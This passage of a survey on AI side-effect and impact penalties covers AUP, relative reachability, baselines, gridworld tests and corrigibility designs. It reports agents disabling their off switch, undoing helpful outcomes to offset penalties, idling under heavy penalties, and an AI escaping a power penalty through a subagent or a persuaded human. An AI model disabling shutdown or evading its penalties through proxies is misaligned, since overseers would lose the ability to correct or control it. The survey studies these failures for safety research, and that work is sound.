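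The scheme fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Each would have to act as though the other were off while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect them to invent complicated explanations and behave unpredictably. They consider having each AI learn a general idea of low impact from the worlds in which the other is off, then apply it when both are on. But the rule "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" also has low impact in every world the AI would learn from, and they found no easy way to exclude such rules. Even without this problem, the method suits only tasks that people can split into parts that are useless on their own.

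### How researchers set the weight now

Recent researchers mostly still choose the weight by hand, in simulations where a bad choice does no damage. The method in *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), for example, trains an agent to change one chosen feature of its surroundings and penalises changes to the others. The penalty divides each change by the feature's range, so that features with large values don't dominate. The overall weight was still chosen by hand, at 10 for two of the learning algorithms and 2 for the third.

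A penalty weight that is too high can cause problems other than idleness. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model with several overlapping penalties for faults in its text, such as repetition and echoing. Together they outweighed the rewards for good writing, and the model fell back on copying its prompts and other familiar text. Its developers cut the penalties by 60–75% to restore the balance. They weren't trying to prevent side effects, but they were adjusting the same kind of trade-off. They could do this by trial and error because bad text is harmless.

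In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) return to listing harms. Their software checks each action of a language-model agent against hand-written rules and subtracts points for violations, such as destructive commands. When agents were trained on the penalty alone, their success fell to zero in every run, as it does when $\mu$ is too high. In a test with real computer commands, agents trained on both the penalty and the task reward committed 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on the task reward alone. The agents trained on both also issued about three times as many productive commands, so they had not become passive. But the small model in this test completed only about a tenth of its tasks with or without the penalty, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a capable model. Impact measures were meant to identify automatically what to penalise, and that problem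 also remains open.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a penalty modelled on AUP and adjusts its weight while the AI is in use. This can keep harm rare over many decisions but can't rule out a single catastrophic one.

### A penalty learned from many tasks

Designers might avoid some of these choices if an AI could learn what to leave alone. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed this after considering penalties written by a designer. They worried that such penalties depend too much on how the designer represents the world. For example, a spinning fan could count as a constant part of a room or as something always changing.

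Amodei and colleagues propose using transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do another. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over the furniture, and even a robot that controls a factory should avoid hitting similar objects. Side effects may therefore have more in common across tasks than the tasks do. Amodei and colleagues suggest training the penalty on many tasks and storing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, separately from those for the task. A designer could then reuse the penalty for a new task. If the penalty had proved safe on one task, it might also be easier to show that it was safe on another.

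They suggest starting with a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past obstacles such as vases. The obstacles would change every time while the goal stayed the same, to test whether the agent had learned to avoid obstacles in general without being explicitly told to. Ultimately, they want a penalty that works in completely new applications.

Barnett reads the proposal differently, with the caveat "if I understand this proposal correctly". In the survey's example, people penalise a system each time it makes a large error, and it gradually becomes less likely to do anything with a large impact. Amodei and colleagues don't specify what feedback would teach the penalty, so penalising errors is one possibility. But Barnett's version could describe the ordinary training of a single system. It omits the separate component that designers could transfer between tasks, which Amodei and colleagues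 considered new.

Barnett's main objection applies to both versions. As AIs become more capable, they will try strategies that nobody has thought of, and a penalty learned from past cases may not cover them. An AI that searches hard for a high score will also tend to find the places where the penalty is mistakenly low. This objection is serious, but its force depends on what the penalty has learned. A penalty that has learned that broken furniture is bad can still apply when the AI breaks furniture in a new way, but it is much less likely to cover a kind of harm that never occurred in training.

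Miret (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, later tested parts of the idea by training a separate "safe agent" that adjusts the main agent's choices to reduce side effects. The safe agent could be reused for other tasks in the same environment without further training, and it matched penalties designed for each task. This supports the hope that side effects are similar across tasks, but a new task in a familiar environment is a much easier test than a completely new application.

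In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot asks people about its actions and learns a penalty of 0, 5 or 10 for no harm, mild harm or severe harm. For example, breaking a vase is mild harm on a carpet and severe harm on a hard floor. The robot groups similar situations and asks more questions in the groups where it has learned most from the answers. It then extends the answers to situations it hasn't asked about.

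This method shows why Barnett's objection is hard to avoid. The robot begins by assuming that none of its actions does harm, so it may not penalise a danger that its questions don't cover. A designer could instead make it treat everything unfamiliar as harmful, but the robot might then do nothing until someone had approved each action. Anand and Saisubramanian also count only immediate effects and assume that people's answers are accurate. They use fixed weights to balance the task against the penalty, so someone must still decide how much the penalty should count, even though the robot learns what to penalise.

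### Penalising influence

Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising an AI's ability to cause side effects. For example, they would rather a cleaning robot left its bucket of water outside a room of delicate electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there. One existing measure of such influence is empowerment, which is how much control an agent has over its future:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

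$A$ stands for the agent's possible future actions and $S'$ for the state that results. $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent locked in a small room has less empowerment than one with the key. Researchers usually reward agents for increasing empowerment, which can teach them to avoid walls and pick up keys even without any other goal. An impact penalty would instead reward agents for keeping their empowerment low.

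A simple penalty on empowerment doesn't work, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, not how much the results matter. If an agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses, there are two possible outcomes, so its empowerment is only one bit. If someone writes down ten harmless yes-or-no choices that the agent makes, there are 1,024 possible records, which gives ten bits. The penalty would therefore count control over the written record ten times as much as control over the blackout. It could also give a robot a reason to smash a vase now, to remove the option of smashing it later.

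Amodei and colleagues still found it encouraging that such a simple formula could capture a general notion of influence, and they left better versions to future research. Turner later raised the further objection, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that empowerment can change abruptly with the number of steps the designer looks ahead. If the designer looks four steps ahead, a robot five steps from an open door appears as confined as one behind a locked door. If the designer looks a few steps further, the measure also counts everything beyond the door.

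## Measuring impact as a change in what the AI can do

Empowerment was an attempt to measure what an agent can do. Barnett uses a similar idea to explain why a presidency or a nuclear war is a big event, and links it to instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means. Money helps with almost any plan, so gaining or losing a lot of it is a big event for almost anyone. Barnett gives no formula for the idea and says there may be a better name for it than "impact". Relative reachability and AUP express it in formulas, but they track what the AI can do, whereas Barnett's examples concern what people can do.

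### From reversible actions to attainable goals

Both formulas assume a Markov decision process, a simple model in which an agent's surroundings are always in one of a fixed set of states. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the surroundings move to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

The simplest way to penalise lost options is to penalise whatever the AI can't undo. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from this idea and define how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

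$$\text{Reach}(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Reachability is the best chance of ever getting from $x$ to $y$ if $\gamma_r$ is 1, and slower routes count for less if it is lower. For example, if a robot needed ten steps to mend a vase and $\gamma_r$ were 0.9, the reachability of the intact vase would fall from 1 to about 0.35.

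The unreachability measure is how hard it is to get from the actual state $s_t$ back to the baseline $b_t$:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; b_t) = 1 - \text{Reach}(s_t; b_t)$$

Any irreversible action gets the maximum score of 1, however much or little it destroys. Relative reachability therefore considers every state $s$ in the set of states $S$, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{Reach}(b_t; s) - \text{Reach}(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

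Suppose a room contains two vases that nobody can mend, and nothing else in it can change, so the room has four possible states. While both vases are intact, the robot can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so relative reachability without discounting gives a penalty of 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only the current state, and the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability gives a penalty of 1 in either case, so it gives a robot that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

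Relative reachability has some of this weakness too. Breaking the first vase adds 1/2 to the measured impact and breaking the second adds 1/4. In a room with three vases, breaking the third would add only 1/8. The measure therefore fails Barnett's linearity test, which requires the third vase to add as much as the second. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would add more than breaking the other ninety-nine combined.

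Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the AI never tries to maximise but uses to measure its impact. For each function $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the AI could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did its best by that function. With $\varnothing$ for the null action, the AI's reward under AUP is

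$$r(s,a) - \mu \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The formula is based on the idea that goals have a lot in common. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes it harder to produce every kind of widget, including the kind its designers should have asked for but didn't. An AI that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if the right one isn't in the set.

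AUP also differs from relative reachability in that it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An AI that acquires a second factory can pursue most goals better, so AUP counts the acquisition as impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein's many-utilities measure also uses a large set of goals, but it depends on how well each goal will probably be met, while AUP depends on how well the AI could pursue it. Suppose an AI takes control of a city's power grid and leaves everything running. The city's prospects may hardly change, so the older measure could be small, but the AUP penalty is large because the AI can now do much more. If the AI then switches off the lights but could switch them on again at once, the older measure could be large while the AUP penalty is small. In a comment on Barnett's sequel, Turner acknowledged the gap between what an AI could do and what people could get it to do. A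 thief could easily return a stolen television, but that doesn't help its owner. In such a case, AUP has to protect people earlier, by penalizing the AI for taking control of the grid.

### Three baselines in small test worlds

Both measures need a baseline. This can be the starting state or the inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing since the start. Turner added the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing instead of its latest action. This baseline updates after each action, so the AI is penalized only once for each change.

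The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end two steps later, the baseline includes the fall, because by then it would happen even if the robot did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts, which they call inaction rollouts, at the moment of the action. In one, the robot puts the vase on the belt and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing at all.

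In the 2019 version of their paper, they tested the combinations in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The table shows how relative reachability did when they used discounting and counted only losses.

| Gridworld | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking a customer's food off the belt | Fails | Passes | Passes |
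| Vase | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner for good | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Off switch | Disabling the switch | Passes | Fails | No result |

In the sushi world, the agent has to walk to a goal square and can get there just as quickly without touching the food. But a customer who eats the sushi makes many states unreachable, so an agent with the starting-state baseline takes the dish away, which is interference. In the vase world, the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent with the inaction baseline puts it back after collecting the reward, which is offsetting. Without discounting, relative reachability passes this test, because moving a vase is reversible and incurs no penalty.

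The choice of deviation measure also matters in the box world. The agent can't restore the starting position after taking either route, so unreachability gives both a penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter route and jams the box in the corner. With relative reachability or AUP, it takes the longer route. In the off-switch world, an agent can reach more states if it disables the switch than if it is shut down. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses therefore disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone.

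Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights for each design and kept the one that worked best by the designer's true standard, which the agent couldn't see. The tests therefore show how each design performs with the best of those weights, but not how to find a safe weight without trial and error.

Even so, they count against Barnett's hope that defining impact relative to an agent could avoid the offsetting and stasis Yudkowsky had described. Relative reachability defines impact this way, yet it produced both problems with the wrong baseline, and changing the baseline removed them. Barnett's hope is more plausible for Yudkowsky's example of an AI that builds vast machinery to hold the weather in place. The machinery would greatly increase what the AI could do, so AUP should penalise it. Relative reachability would not, because it counts only losses. None of the gridworlds tested this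 case.

### Random goals and the off switch

Turner and colleagues ran five similar gridworlds. By default they used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. These functions made the agent careful even though they contained no information about boxes, vases or people. When Turner and colleagues varied the number of functions, five were enough to produce this effect. They took this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to pursue others.

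The agent never completed its task once the weight $\mu$ exceeded 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue nothing, so every auxiliary value fell to zero. The fraction in the formula was then 1, and the reward for finishing was $1 - \mu$, which is negative when $\mu$ is above 1. A designer can therefore start with $\mu$ at 1 and lower it, but only because finishing this task reduces every auxiliary value to zero.

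The basic version of AUP disabled its off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the AI stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996. If the AI disables the switch now, it can expect a total of $1/(1 - 0.996) = 250$. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, and can expect $0.996 \times 250 = 249$. The penalty, before scaling, is the difference of 1. If the AI kept doing nothing, it would be shut down and receive a total of 0, so the penalty should have been 250.

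The fault is that $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, the term for doing nothing, describes an AI that waits for only one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. Turner and colleagues fixed this by comparing longer rollouts. In one, the AI disables the switch and then does nothing until the ninth step, and in the other it does nothing throughout. The AI ends up running in the first and shut down in the second, so the comparison now captures the full difference.

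With this repair, AUP passed all five tests. Versions with a different baseline, or with a penalty only for losses, each failed at least one. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five too if it used the same baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. AUP therefore succeeded more because of these choices than because it switched from states to goals. The repaired agent also had a perfect model of its world, which no AI outside a simulation has.

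Penalising gains also has a drawback. A commenter on Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post that introduced AUP, observed that the button in the off-switch world could be a supervisor's signal or an obstacle. The AI should respect the signal and remove the obstacle, but the gridworld doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

### A larger test world

We can't tell from a gridworld with a few dozen states whether a handful of random goals would be enough elsewhere. *Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner and Ratzlaff, 2020) describes a test in SafeLife, a benchmark with randomly generated levels and millions of possible states. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns and breaking up red ones. It should also leave green patterns alone, but its reward doesn't depend on them, and an ordinary agent often makes them grow wildly.

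A separate random reward for each of millions of states would be far too hard to learn. Turner and Ratzlaff instead trained a neural network to compress each view of the level into 16 numbers, and used one random weighted sum of those numbers as the only auxiliary reward. The agent completed most levels flawlessly, though it had some trouble generalising. If AUP worked by tracking which states the agent could reach, a larger world should have required many more auxiliary goals. Turner and Ratzlaff concluded that it works in some other way, but knew of no theory to explain the result.

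The SafeLife results are much better evidence than the gridworlds that AUP can prevent side effects without making an agent useless. They are weak evidence about shutdown, because the SafeLife agent used no rollouts, and in the gridworlds the version without rollouts disabled the off switch. Turner wrote in June 2021 that AUP would probably solve much of the side-effects problem for an AI below human level that serves one person and handles nearby objects. But effects on the other side of the world might not change what the AI itself can do, so AUP might not penalize them.

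### Whether a measure can be value-free, safe and useful

Shah's main objection, which Barnett quotes in the sequel, is that three aims conflict: an impact measure should not depend on human values, should prevent every catastrophic plan, and should leave the AI able to do something useful. Shah noted that a constant penalty of 1.01, on a task worth at most 1, would meet nearly all of Turner's requirements for an impact measure but would stop the AI from doing anything. Even a less crude penalty could have this effect if most useful actions made people slightly more likely to switch the AI off, since that would change its chances of achieving any goal.

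SafeLife partly answers the worry about usefulness, but not the one about values. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna agreed with Shah that a measure both useful and independent of values is probably impossible. Krakovna cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The loss matters only if the water was special, and only someone who knows what people want can tell whether it was. Krakovna was still content for a measure to draw on human values, for example by describing the world in terms that people care about or by giving more weight to some future tasks than to others.

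This concession weakens one argument for the approach. In *Reframing Impact* (2019), Turner argued that a safeguard should still work when the attempt to teach an AI human values has failed. If the safeguard depends on some of the same knowledge, it could fail too. How serious this problem is depends on how much of that knowledge the measure requires, and recognising that the water in the bucket might matter takes less than deciding what to do with it.

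### The unsettled baseline

The stepwise baseline did best in the gridworlds, but it also has trouble with the car that crashes if the AI does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the AI isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Turner and Ratzlaff mention the opposite fault, that the AI is penalized at every step for not crashing. They reply that the designer should keep the stepwise comparison but define "doing nothing" better. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that "doing nothing" could mean following the road, but they see no easy way to define such a default for every task.

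By 2021, Krakovna had given up the stepwise baseline for a different reason. On AXRP, Krakovna described a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline is what would happen if the robot did nothing more: the door would stay open and burglars could come in. Closing the door departs from that baseline, so the robot is penalized for undoing an effect of its own action. Some offsetting of this kind is therefore desirable, and the inaction baseline, in which nobody opened the door, allows it.

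But the inaction baseline also allows the robot to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna had come to blame this partly on the reward function, which rewarded taking the vase off the belt but not keeping it intact. In an early version of the test, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward repeatedly. Filan replied that a designer can't list everything good that should follow from, say, a cure for cancer, and Krakovna agreed that this was hard. The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant the longer an AI runs. Resetting the baseline after each task might help, but Krakovna found that ad hoc and had no better answer. Krakovna was more confident that any good measure would involve a change in the available options.

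### Subagents

AUP restrains only the AI that carries the penalty. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's 2020 result that an AI can escape a penalty on its own gains in power by building a second AI, called a subagent. The first AI's abilities stay about the same while the subagent acquires the factories. This works only if the first AI can't control the subagent once the subagent starts acting, since otherwise the subagent's powers would count as the first AI's own. Building the subagent must also not incur a large penalty. Naiff and Goel consider these conditions fairly easy to meet, and add that the AI could also persuade a human to act for it.

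In 2018, a commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* imagined an extreme case in which the AI releases a subagent that kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as the people would have. In the same post, Turner described a related difficulty with earlier measures. If an AI is penalized for every change in the world, it has a reason to stop other people from changing things, but if it isn't penalized for what others do, it has a reason to get them to make changes on its behalf. AUP was meant to avoid both problems, but the subagent brings back the second problem.

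Relative reachability doesn't have the same loophole, because a subagent can't hide the first AI's losses. But it places no limit on gains, and Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough AI could do great damage while keeping all its own options open. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables has an advantage here because it measures the state of the world, regardless of whether the AI or its subagent changed it.

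### A narrower purpose for AUP

The 2018 version of AUP used every computable utility function as an auxiliary goal. A year later, in a comment on Barnett's sequel, Turner called this a mistake and "a total red herring". The purpose was to build an AI that achieves its goal without gaining or losing power, and the AI's own goal could be enough to measure that. An AI that makes paperclips would be penalized for becoming more or less able to make them. This version needs no list of other goals, but it prevents fewer side effects. The AI could break a vase without penalty, because doing so wouldn't change its ability to make paperclips. Turner had shifted the emphasis from side effects in general to the pursuit of power.

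Recent work uses AUP as one part of a larger system. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight of a similar penalty during use. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes such a penalty in a design for a corrigible AI, which accepts correction and shutdown. The AI has five goals in strict order of priority: defer to humans, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact and do its task. Nayebi caps the value of the task, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, and sets the weights so that lower goals can't outweigh higher ones. Nayebi proves that when the AI plays a simple one-round game with a human, its best policy is always to wait for the human's decision and leave the switch working.

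The ordering largely replaces the search for a middle value of $\mu$, and AUP is no longer the only protection for the off switch. But the best policy in the proof has an impact penalty of exactly zero, and most useful work outside a game changes something. Nayebi's penalty also differs from the original AUP penalty, despite sharing its name. It compares the expected value of each auxiliary function before and after the action, while the original compares the highest value the AI could achieve. Unless the designer picks functions that describe abilities, such as whether the off switch still works, Nayebi's penalty is closer to Armstrong and Levinstein's many-utilities measure than to Turner's.
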